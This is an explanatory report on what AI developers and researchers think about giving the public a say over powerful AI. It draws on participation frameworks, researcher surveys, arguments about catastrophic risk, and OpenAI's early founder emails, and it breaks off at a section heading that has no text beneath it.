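# What AI developers think about giving the public a say over powerful AI

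## What does public participation in AI mean, and which decisions could it cover?

Public participation in AI is any process that lets people outside the AI companies and the expert community influence a decision about AI. It could be as limited as an online survey about a chatbot's manners or as strong as a legal veto over the training of a new system. The subject has become pressing because a few companies now make most of the decisions. In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) cites a Stanford University count in which industry produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025. The most capable models come from the frontier AI companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of them are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

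Voters have had little part in decisions about AI so far. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to regulate themselves, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up an industry body to coordinate safety testing. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now, and the Public Isn't in the Room*, objects that these arrangements were made in private meetings, without legislation or a public vote.

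In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses the AI industry's "prophets" of spreading the idea that only they can keep humanity safe from what they make. Whether AI developers really think that is an empirical question, but nobody can answer it while "participation", "democratic" and "trust" each mean several things.

### Arnstein's ladder

The standard tool for sorting kinds of participation comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had advised the federal government on Model Cities, a programme for run-down urban neighbourhoods, and had seen officials call almost anything "participation". *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks these practices on eight rungs by how much power they give citizens. Arnstein did not count the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as participation. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation)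 tokenism. In her view, only the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) gave people real power over the result.

For AI, three steps do most of the work:

1. Information: people learn what someone else is deciding.
2. Consultation: people give their views, and the organiser remains free to ignore them.
3. Binding power: the public, or those who answer to it, can decide or veto.

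Two of Arnstein's cases show how the second step differs from the third. In New Haven, officials who had already written a grant proposal called a large meeting and asked for a show of hands on each item, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's application and rewrote the section on their own role. They won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, and the city's planners had to settle any differences with the residents' organisation before submitting anything to the city council. The council still kept the final veto, as federal law required.

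Consultation can still change a decision. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shops were overcharging them. The residents explained that those shops also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. Arnstein objected that consultation does not guarantee such a result. She also warned that a ladder describing real participation might need 150 rungs, and that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc.

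In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to AI, with levels from 0 to 5. Suppose a company needs rules on whether its AI may try to persuade people. At level 0, the company writes them alone. At level 1, a representative group of citizens makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes. At level 2, the group writes the actual rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them through a procedure it set beforehand. At level 3, the company gives up that veto. At level 4, the binding process starts automatically under conditions set in advance, and at level 5, citizens also control when and how such processes run. Level 2 is the useful addition because it shows how a company could give up only some of its discretion.

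By this scale, the best-known company exercises, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's Community Forums, reach only level 1. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI companies and three outside specialists. They found a piecemeal approach that gave participants no decision-making power. Governments have not clearly done better. According to *Lost in Translation* (2025), the United States, Colombia and Australia all informed and consulted people about AI policy but did little to empower them. A preference for consultation is therefore weak evidence that AI developers differ from other institutions.

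A higher step is not always better, either. Ovadya and colleagues caution that if participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, a binding process commits everyone to a poor decision.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

AI companies say "democratise" far more often than "participation", and they usually mean something other than participation by it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the term.

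| What spreads | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | Microsoft's plan to put AI into every application people use |
| Development | BigScience, in which over 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages |
| Profits | The proposed Windfall Clause, under which a company binds itself to donate part of its profits once they pass a threshold such as 1 percent of world economic output |
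| Governance | A citizens' assembly, whose members organisers choose by lot to mirror a population, deliberating on an AI policy after hearing experts |

Only the last involves public participation in decisions. The other three spread access or money, which a company can do while still making every decision itself.

The four can also conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which a malicious user could use to design toxins. A society might let only a few licensed researchers use the tool but make the resulting medicines available to everyone who needs them, which would restrict use while spreading the benefits. A public with real power over AI might also vote to restrict access to some models, so democratic governance would reduce democratic use. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, since wide access is only worth having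 if the people it affects want it. Someone who regards access to technology as an individual liberty will not accept that ranking.

Some people favour public participation in one sense and oppose it in another. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley wants citizens to have control over catastrophic risks and concentrated corporate power, but rejects majority votes on whether a product may exist or what values a model should have. Masley imagines a town, 80 percent Catholic, voting on whether its Muslim minority may build a mosque. The town would probably reject it. This worry about majorities imposing a way of life is compatible with wanting voters to be able to stop a dangerous technology.

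The word "democratising" is therefore a poor guide to what a developer believes. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined how machine-learning researchers use the term and found that 75 percent of the papers gave no goal for it. Among the others, the goal was mainly wider access and use. An engineer who supports democratising AI may never have thought about sharing control of it. Some leaders do distinguish access from control. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman (2026), promises access for everyone and also says that key decisions should go through "democratic processes" and not rest with AI companies alone. He does not specify which decisions or which processes.

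### The decisions at stake

Five decisions come up again and again, and a person's view on one is a bad predictor of their view on the others.

The largest decision the public could have a say in is whether to build superintelligence at all. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, launched a statement calling for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) cites the statement alongside the institute's own poll, in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Taken literally, requiring public buy-in gives the public a veto. But the statement does not explain how to establish buy-in, and polling people only consults them without giving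 them the decision.

The public could also have a say over how fast AI is developed. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They proposed no specific role for the public. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) start from the same worry but want a citizens' assembly drawn from all of humanity, independent of companies and governments, to set the pace.

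A third decision is which values an AI should follow. Companies currently set these in a model rulebook, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) separates the technical problem of making a system obey constraints from the normative problem of choosing them. Developers often train models on thousands of human judgements about which answers are better. This is not a public vote on values, because the method works equally well with judgements from the general public or from a panel of philosophers, and someone still has to decide whose judgements to use.

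The fourth set of decisions is about who may use AI and for what. It includes whether to release a model for anyone to download, license risky tools, or refuse certain customers, including governments. For example, OpenAI's principles for national security work rule out supporting mass domestic surveillance. Many people will welcome that rule, but it means a private company is setting limits on an elected government.

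The last decision is who receives the gains from AI. Legislatures already have binding power over this through taxation, so the dispute is mostly about whether taxes would be enough if a few companies made enormous profits.

Hardly anyone wants a public vote on every decision about AI. Ovadya and colleagues argue that the case for a vote is stronger when a decision affects third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort of asking the public. Building superintelligence seems to meet all three conditions very clearly. Choosing a chatbot's default tone probably doesn't meet them all, at least while users can switch to a competitor.

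### Three claims of distrust and a claim of right

"Only a few can be trusted" sounds like one belief. It contains at least three, and different evidence bears on each.

One objection to giving the public a say is that people lack the knowledge. Researchers can test this by giving ordinary people time, information and access to experts, then examining what they decide. The objection is also more plausible for some decisions than for others. Few people can judge a training method, but that doesn't mean they can't judge how much risk is worth taking for cheaper medicine.

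Another worry is that the public, or the governments acting in its name, would misuse the power. More knowledge would not help, since a well-informed majority can still mistreat a minority and a competent government can still spy on its citizens. Assessing this worry requires comparing how majorities and governments behave with how companies do, because companies can misuse power too. Someone with this worry might accept a public veto on dangerous projects but refuse to let any government direct the technology.

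The remaining claim is that there is no time, or no safe way, to ask the public. Landemore and Tang describe "If we slow down, China wins" as the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding regulation. A developer could believe this and still think the public is wise and decent. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes can be very slow but don't have to be if people invest in better ones. The disagreement is hard to settle because it is partly about institutions that don't exist yet.

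A different position, opposed to all three, is that the public has a right to decide, whatever its competence. Philosophers have long distinguished between defending democracy by its results and defending it as an inherently fair method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The claim that the public has a right to decide is a defense of the second kind. It concerns legitimacy, which is a decision-maker's right to decide for others, rather than how well they are likely to decide. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies this claim to AI, arguing that because AI already shapes who gets a loan or a university place, the people affected should have a say in its objectives.

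Steingrüber and Baum explain the reasoning in more detail. Reasonable people disagree about values, and no one can prove that their own are correct. An expert who builds particular values into an AI therefore cannot justify imposing them on others on the grounds that they are true. Giving everyone affected a say is meant to justify the choice politically, since it cannot be justified theoretically. Steingrüber and Baum think the argument is promising but incomplete. It works only if an AI's values can coerce its users, if that coercion would be illegitimate, if a democratic procedure would solve the problem, and if rule by experts could not. They lean toward a mixture of expert judgement and public input, with safeguards against monopoly.

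People disagree widely about whether the public can make good decisions about AI, and about how much that should matter. Not all of developers' arguments depend on this question. Evidence that the public knows little about AI does not refute the claim that people have a right to a say, and a successful citizens' assembly would not reassure someone whose main fear is the government.

### Whose beliefs, and how anyone could know them

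An AI developer is anyone who builds advanced AI or directs its building, including researchers, engineers, founders and executives. These people have very unequal power. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and rank-and-file technical staff, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. Amodei can change what a company does, while most engineers can argue, sign statements or resign. A survey of engineers is therefore a poor guide to what chief executives think, and vice versa.

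People's public statements, private beliefs and actions can also differ. An episode from November 2026 shows how easily these get mixed up. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes a report by the news site Axios, based on unnamed sources, that a common view inside Anthropic favours handing some of humanity's decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he believed in surrendering human free will to AI, and said that a constant theme of his essays was the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern it. Both the report and his denial could be accurate, since the report described a view among staff and Amodei was speaking only about his own.

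Private belief is the hardest of the three to determine. Three of the twelve people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed would not allow themselves to be quoted, even though the topic was much less sensitive than superintelligence. Conduct is easier to observe but ambiguous. A company that never consults the public may distrust it, or may find consultation too expensive, an obstacle that came up in the same interviews. A company's conduct is more revealing when sharing power would go against its interests, such as whether it makes a public, legally binding commitment to accept an answer it may not like.

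## What do AI researchers and engineers say about involving the public?

Much of the evidence on how AI researchers see the public comes from one survey. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository since 2020. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 of the responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* and think the survey is the largest of its kind.

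The respondents worked in 92 countries, and a quarter of them were in the United States. But 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations and only 23 percent in industry or government, so the results mostly describe academics. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only about 4 percent of the people invited were included in the analysis. UCL did not pay respondents, and people interested in AI's place in society were probably the most likely to answer. If so, the survey overstates how much the average researcher cares about the public's role.

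### Involvement after the building is done

Researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", according to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a report by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation. Upstream decisions are about what to research, what to build and how. Downstream decisions are about what happens once a system leaves the lab, such as whether a hospital or a police force should use it. With only a downstream role, the public could help decide who may use AI and for what, but not whether to build superintelligence or how fast.

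The same report found that researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, in which people mistrust a technology because they don't understand it, so the remedy is to explain it better. O'Donovan and colleagues consider the model flawed, but their results show that its premises are common. Researchers in universities, companies and the public sector agreed in similar numbers that most people do not understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand those risks. Researchers who hold these views don't necessarily want to exclude the public.

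The survey also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, 5.4 percent mentioned the public's poor understanding of AI, and 0.1 percent, or about four people, mentioned the public's lack of involvement in governing it. One of them complained that companies deploy systems "without asking opinion of general public".

That ratio of roughly fifty to one shows how rarely researchers think of the public's exclusion unprompted. It doesn't measure opposition to public participation, since a researcher could support a citizens' assembly and still worry more about fraud.

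Respondents mentioned corporate power more often. About 4 percent of answers mentioned control by a few dominant actors, 3 percent the profit motive and 2 percent the conduct of big technology companies, with some overlap. When asked directly, a majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Most also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, which would give more people access to the models but wouldn't change who governs them. Many researchers seem to want power taken away from companies without thinking of giving it to the public.

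Public Voices in AI, the larger British project that included the UCL survey, gives a more positive account. Its *How to build the AI-enabled society* reports an "enormous appetite" among AI researchers, developers and decision-makers for involving the public from the outset. The project team formed this impression while presenting its findings between March and June 2025, presumably to people who already had some interest in the subject. The UCL survey is better evidence about people without that interest.

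### Responsibility and consent

Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems should be "held responsible" for what their systems do. O'Donovan and colleagues did not expect this, because developers of a technology have often shifted responsibility to its users.

However, someone who agreed with the statement may have meant only that developers should answer for harm, in the way that an engineer answers for a collapsed bridge without having decided whether the town needed it. Or they may have meant that developers should be the ones to look after AI's effects on society, which is closer to a claim to authority. The phrase "held responsible" suggests the first meaning, but the survey can't rule out the second.

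The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation reports that researchers and the public also differed on who should make sure people use AI safely.

Researchers were more willing to give outsiders power over training data. Only one in four thought companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65 percent wanted companies either to get explicit permission from creators or to let them opt out. Among academic researchers, 47 percent wanted explicit permission, as did 43 percent of those in industry. Among the British public, 37 percent did, but a quarter answered "don't know". Of those who gave an opinion, about half wanted explicit permission, close to the share among researchers.

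Requiring permission would let people veto the use of their own work in training, which gives them much more power than consultation does. But a novelist could keep a book out of a training set and still have no influence over what the finished model does. Someone could support this kind of consent and also oppose any collective vote on AI.

### Few researchers put extinction first

Answers to the open question suggest that most researchers do not share some AI developers' view that the technology is too dangerous to leave to ordinary politics. If they did, one would expect extinction to dominate their worries, but only 3 percent of the answers concerned existential risk, meaning the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and lost jobs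 (7 percent). Karanam, who coded most of the answers by hand, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure was about the same in universities and in industry.

The question asked for only one worry, so the share of researchers who take extinction seriously may be higher than the 3 percent who named it. A researcher could put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and still worry most about what criminals will do with AI next year. Another 4 percent of answers concerned alignment and control, which means making AI systems pursue what people want and keeping them under human control. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe would describe their concern in those words.

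The same question might also get quite different answers today, because the survey dates from the summer of 2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* notes that this was before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and by 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies were asking for ways to pace its development.

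Researchers rarely think of giving the public a veto, and a belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable may explain this better than fear does. In the survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, is inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, although in the whole sample four in ten opposed this and only 29 percent supported it. Anyone who thinks AGI will arrive whatever people decide has little reason to ask the public whether to build it, but could still want the public's advice on what to do afterwards.

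The results also roughly test the idea that the public worries about the wrong things. UCL gave researchers the same list of possible harms that Britain's Office for National Statistics had shown the public in 2023. Both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about benefits. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers said AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, against 36 percent of the public. Developers would therefore probably be right to expect voters to be less keen on AI than researchers are. But the gap is hard to attribute to public ignorance alone, since the people who build a technology have their own reasons to believe in it.

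People at companies were more likely than academics to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 percent versus 4 percent) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9 percent versus 7 percent), while almost none of them named environmental damage. The two groups were otherwise similar. These results are weak evidence about frontier AI companies because the industry group included anyone at any company who was listed as an author on an AI paper.

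### Whom researchers trust

A separate question is who should have power instead of the public, and the best evidence on it is old. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers in September and October 2019, all of whom had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences. They had contacted 3,030 people, and their 17 percent response rate was much better than UCL's. Their respondents, too, were more likely to be academics than the people who did not respond.

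Each researcher saw five organisations picked at random from a longer list. They rated how much they would trust each one to act "in the best interests of the public" if it could strongly shape advanced AI, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

Researchers trusted scientific bodies most. Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations, such as the physics laboratory CERN, scored above 2, compared with 1.98 for the European Union and 1.74 for the United Nations. Among companies, researchers trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft most, and Facebook (now Meta) least of the American ones. They gave the American and Chinese governments low scores.

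The American public had different views about which institutions to trust. In a 2018 survey that asked 2,000 US adults similar questions, the United Nations scored only 1.06, while the US military was among the most trusted institutions at 1.56. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73.

In 2019, researchers tended to favour a small group of trustworthy people, mostly scientists and international officials. They trusted AI companies noticeably less. Zhang and colleagues note that the most trusted bodies played a fairly small part in developing or managing AI. The list of bodies included no parliament, citizens' assembly or other group made up of ordinary people, so researchers could not have expressed trust in the public.

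Some technical staff think they have a right to refuse work that a democratic government wants from them. In 2018, some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse images, and Google decided not to renew its contract. In the survey, 59 percent of researchers supported that decision and 9 percent opposed it. If their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to resign. Such refusals can be seen as acts of conscience or as engineers overruling voters.

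Researchers also rated managing the risks of US-China competition over AI as less important than the US public did, at 1.77 out of 3 against 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the wording lowered the researchers' score, because some may have thought the risk was real but that companies and governments couldn't manage it. Even so, researchers in 2019 were less persuaded that competition with China leaves no time to consult anyone than company leaders' later speeches might suggest.

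These scores may no longer hold, because researchers rated OpenAI just after it moved away from being a non-profit and three years before ChatGPT was released.

More recent evidence suggests that American experts and the American public agree about regulation. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, compared 5,410 US adults with about a thousand experts. The experts were far more enthusiastic about AI, but similar shares of both groups wanted more control over AI in their own lives, and both worried that regulation would be too weak.

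This suggests that the profession is open to outside control. But personal control is different from political control. A person who wants to be able to switch off an AI feature on their phone isn't necessarily asking for a vote on how companies train their models. Wanting stronger regulation is closer to wanting binding power for the public, at least where an elected legislature writes the rules. But people who want stronger regulation may still prefer that specialists write the rules.

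Pew's experts were also a broad group. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the study, researcher Brian Kennedy explains that the team found them through 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024, on subjects ranging from technical research to business, ethics and social science. All of them lived in the United States. Kennedy says the results represent only the experts who responded, because there is no complete list of AI experts that the team could use to adjust the answers. Many of these experts study AI without building it, so engineers may not share their support for regulation.

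### What happens when staff try to involve the public

People who have tried to bring the public into an AI company describe a different set of problems. Groves and colleagues interviewed twelve people between September 2022 and January 2023. They recruited through 47 personal invitations and posts on two message boards for people working on responsible technology. Twelve people explicitly declined, a couple of them citing burnout. Many of those who accepted were already interested in public participation, so the study covers the difficulties faced by people sympathetic to the idea, and we can't tell from it what their coworkers thought.

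The interviewees saw participation as a good thing, for two main reasons. Some thought a company has an obligation to learn about the problems of the people its technology affects. Others thought participation was good business, because products that meet people's needs make more money. Some staff who wanted to reduce bias disliked having to present the work to colleagues as a way of increasing revenue.

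Both reasons support only consulting the public. One interviewee came closer to saying that the public has a right to be involved. The interviewee said that people who posted pictures online in 2007 could not have known that a company would train a model on them more than a decade later, "so the public should have a say".

When Groves and colleagues asked which methods they had used, the interviewees mostly named ones they had heard of, such as citizens' juries, cooperatives and co-design workshops. They most often cited consulting people outside the company, usually specialists, about a product's design or usability. Two suggested that open-sourcing a model might count as participation. Most interviewees did not feel able to describe what their own company was doing. Because the interviewees had a special interest in the subject, Groves and colleagues conclude that the companies were probably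 doing very little.

The obstacles went beyond cost:

- **Ownership.** Nobody knew whose job participation was. Staff who took it on got little recognition, and one interviewee thought that leading such work put a person at odds with the direction of the company.
- **Competing priorities.** One interviewee wanted to do more participatory work but considered it less urgent than making language models truthful.
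- **Fear of exploiting people.** Many worried about using participants, especially from disadvantaged groups, to make the company look good. One remembered a project in which someone told the team to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants.
- **Secrecy.** Publishing the methods could give away intellectual property or invite bad publicity. One interviewee added that five years of critical headlines had not hurt the share price or revenue.
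- **General-purpose models.** People can give useful views on a particular product. It is much harder to ask them about a model with thousands of possible uses. One team had invited members of the public to discuss the benefits and harms of AI in general, and the company did not find the results useful.

Some doubts about the public's competence appear in the interviews, but they are not prominent. One interviewee wondered how to engage people who are affected by the most advanced systems but know little about them. Most of the other obstacles would remain even if everyone at the company thought the public was wise. The demand for a different answer is a serious exception, because it suggests that somebody wanted the public's approval but had no interest in its opinion.

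Most interviewees saw a role for regulation in encouraging companies to involve the public. Two cited the US approval process for medical devices, which requires developers to involve patients, but another expected companies to look for ways around any such rule. These employees wanted the law to push their own employers, which suggests that not all AI developers want to keep outsiders out. But twelve interviews can only show that such views exist, not how common they are. The interviews also began before ChatGPT came out, when the companies had less money and power to lose.

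### The people the surveys miss

All three surveys found their respondents through papers or conferences. This is a poor way to reach the people who matter most here, such as chief executives, who rarely write papers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may under-represent industry researchers who work on products. O'Donovan and colleagues worry that AI researchers will become harder to hear from as more of the work moves into companies with reasons to be secretive.

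Employees of the frontier AI companies did sign *Pacing the Frontier*, but because it is a petition, it shows only how many signed, not what the other employees think.

The closest thing to a survey of AI leaders is a study of magazine interviews, *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025). It covered the 100 people *Time* magazine named as the most influential in AI in 2023, of whom 43 were chief executives and founders and 11 were billionaires. Three of the study's researchers read the interviews, marked passages about AI's uses and effects, and sorted them into hopes and fears. They then compared these with the views of 330 Americans selected to match the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning.

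The public feared that AI would get out of control and saw few benefits, while the influential people saw many benefits and talked a lot about regulation. Among the influential people, academics, younger people and non-billionaires had views closer to the public's. Influential women and people of colour often disagreed with women and people of colour in the public sample, so appointing more diverse leaders might not make leaders' views more representative.

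Moreira and colleagues suggest that the influential people *Time* interviewed stress regulation to draw attention away from making money. The interviews can't support that, since what someone tells a magazine isn't evidence of their motive. *Time* also tailored its questions to each person, so a leader who never mentioned the public may not have been asked about it. And the list includes artists, scholars and political advisers as well as company heads.

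Journalists can get closer to private opinion, but they know less about how common it is. The Axios report on Anthropic staff who favour handing some decisions to AI is an example. If it is accurate, some staff may doubt the judgement of every human group, including their own managers, a possibility none of the surveys explored. But Axios called the view common, and readers can't tell whether that means a tenth of the staff or most of them. A researcher who spent months watching a company at work could do better. Groves and colleagues called for this kind of ethnographic study of ongoing participation projects.

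### What a better survey would ask

A more useful survey would sample staff at the frontier AI companies and record each person's role and seniority, so that readers don't mistake junior engineers' views for those of executives. The companies would probably have to cooperate, and whether they agreed to would itself be informative. An outside body would need to hold the answers, because employees won't be candid if their managers can identify them.

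It would also have to stop asking about "the public" and "AI" in general. A researcher might want a citizens' assembly to write a chatbot's values, a regulator to approve dangerous models, and nobody at all to vote on research topics. Questions like these would separate such views:

- Should a national legislature be able to forbid your company from training a more capable model, even if the company considers the model safe?
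- If a well-informed citizens' assembly disagreed with your company about how its AI should behave, who should have the last word?
- Which worries you most about giving the public binding power: that people know too little, that a majority or a government would misuse it, or that there is no time?
- Would you trust your own company's leadership more than the legislature with the same decision? Would you still do so if a rival company's leaders held the power?

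The last question matters because distrusting the public is a reason for rule by a few only if those few are more trustworthy. Someone who trusts neither the voters nor a rival company's chief executive may want limits on everyone.

The wording of the questions would still be a problem. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers that used surveys to study public views of AI, and found that 38 had no feedback from participants at the design stage. They recommend writing the questions with the people they concern. For a survey of AI developers, that would mean testing the questions on engineers, who might object that "binding power" could mean anything from a court order to a referendum. It would also mean testing them on members of the public, who may care about decisions that engineers would not think to list.

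Some views would be awkward to admit even under a promise of anonymity, such as preferring not to let voters decide. Social scientists can measure such views with a list experiment. Half the respondents see a list of harmless statements, and the other half see the same list with the sensitive statement added. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so no individual's view is exposed. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who hold the sensitive view.

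## Why would fear of catastrophe lead developers to keep control among a few?

Few AI researchers name extinction as their main worry, but several founders of the frontier AI companies did so before they had built anything. "Catastrophist" here is a neutral term for someone who thinks advanced AI has a serious chance of causing mass death or permanent loss of human control. Catastrophists wrote much of the case both for and against keeping powerful AI in a few hands.

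### Knowledge that should not spread

Part of the case for keeping control among a few is that some inventions are too dangerous for everyone to have. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are useful, and grey ones, which also do some harm. A black ball would be an invention that destroys civilisation by default.

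Bostrom's main example is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make. Real nuclear weapons need rare materials and a huge industrial effort, but physicists could not have been sure of that before they did the work. If people could have made a bomb in a kitchen from common materials, someone among the world's billions would have built one, and others would have followed.

Bostrom argues only that nobody should be confident that the urn contains no black ball. If it does contain one, he thinks the world would need "greatly amplified capacities for preventive policing and global governance", which are powers of states. His argument is a reason not to give everyone access to the strongest models, but it isn't a reason to keep the public from deciding who gets access, because an elected government could restrict access at least as legitimately as a company could.

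### Why the careful builder wants a lead

Two years earlier, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom had asked what would happen if AI developers published their code and methods. He distinguished the control problem of making an AI do what its designers intend from the political problem of making sure the people it empowers use it for the common good.

Openness makes the control problem harder because it makes the race between developers closer. Suppose a finished system needs six more months of safety work. If everyone has the same algorithms, a developer who does that work loses the lead to one who skips it. Or suppose the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version. Only a developer who is far ahead could use the safe version without losing the lead. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely at least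 one will go ahead without safeguards.

A small project with a big lead could therefore act in time when many competing projects could not. Bostrom suggests that it might use its lead to create enough global coordination to stop anyone from launching a more dangerous system. He calls a world with a single coordinated decision-making body at the top a "singleton", and he points out that many people's wishes could shape one. But the project would have to create the singleton first, so for a while a handful of people would hold more power than anyone else on Earth, and everyone else would depend on them to give it up.

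Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. But Bostrom thought its political effects were probably negative on balance for someone whose priority is avoiding extinction, because a world with many independent AI powers might be unable to coordinate on anything.

He still favoured openness about safety methods, goals and plans, and wanted outsiders to be able to supervise an AI project. One reason he gives is that developers can fool themselves about an AI's safety more easily than about its abilities, because abilities are easier to test. A company following this advice could keep its code secret but tell the public what it plans to build, and the public could then object.

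Bostrom left open how far the general public should be involved. He wrote that technocrats might point to the European debate over genetically modified crops and conclude that scientific and political elites should have dominated it. Supporters of direct democracy might answer that the issue is too important to leave to programmers, chief executives and government insiders. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described disagreement about openness among people worried about AI safety and wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values.

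### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

OpenAI's founders discussed the same arguments in emails between 2015 and 2018, which became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder, later sued the company. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first.

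A month later, Altman proposed that five people govern the project: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious what that required, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk replied, "Agree on all". Altman had also promised to support all regulation, so he was not trying to avoid government oversight, but his plan gave the public no role.

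By November, he was planning a nonprofit with a conventional board. In an email published in OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone could release a technology that might endanger humanity.

The founders used different language for the public. While drafting the launch announcement, Altman wrote that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few", and Musk wrote of a future "desired by the sum of humanity". They planned to achieve this mainly by spreading the technology and its benefits, but only within limits. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk a blog post arguing that open publication could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer. He wrote that everyone should benefit from AI but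 that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing was the right strategy because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) includes the exchange as evidence that Musk had agreed from the start to OpenAI becoming less open.

In 2017 OpenAI's founders began to worry about each other. They had concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars and that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money. Musk wanted to be chief executive, own a majority of the shares and initially control the board. In September, Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him in an email that this gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in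 which Musk could become a dictator himself. In the same email, they told Altman that they had been unable to fully trust his judgement during the negotiations.

Musk's proposal, at least as written, was less extreme than one-man rule. He expected his initial control to fade as the board grew to twelve people, or sixteen "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". He wanted a quarter of the influence for himself. Each member would need a deep understanding of technology, a basic understanding of AI and "strong & sensible morals". Existing members would choose the new ones.

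The founders clearly saw dictatorship as one of the catastrophes to avoid. Their remedy was to add more people they considered wise. They came closest to public authority in a list Brockman sent Musk in July 2017, which set out three stages for OpenAI: a non-profit, then a for-profit, then "Government project (when: ??)".

Brockman also saw the danger in trying to build powerful AI first. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

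OpenAI chose which emails to publish on its own site to defend itself against Musk. (A jury eventually found that he had sued too late, according to Semafor.) But the founders wrote them to each other about a company that barely existed, so the emails are probably better evidence of what they believed than anything they said in public talks.

### The unilateralist's curse

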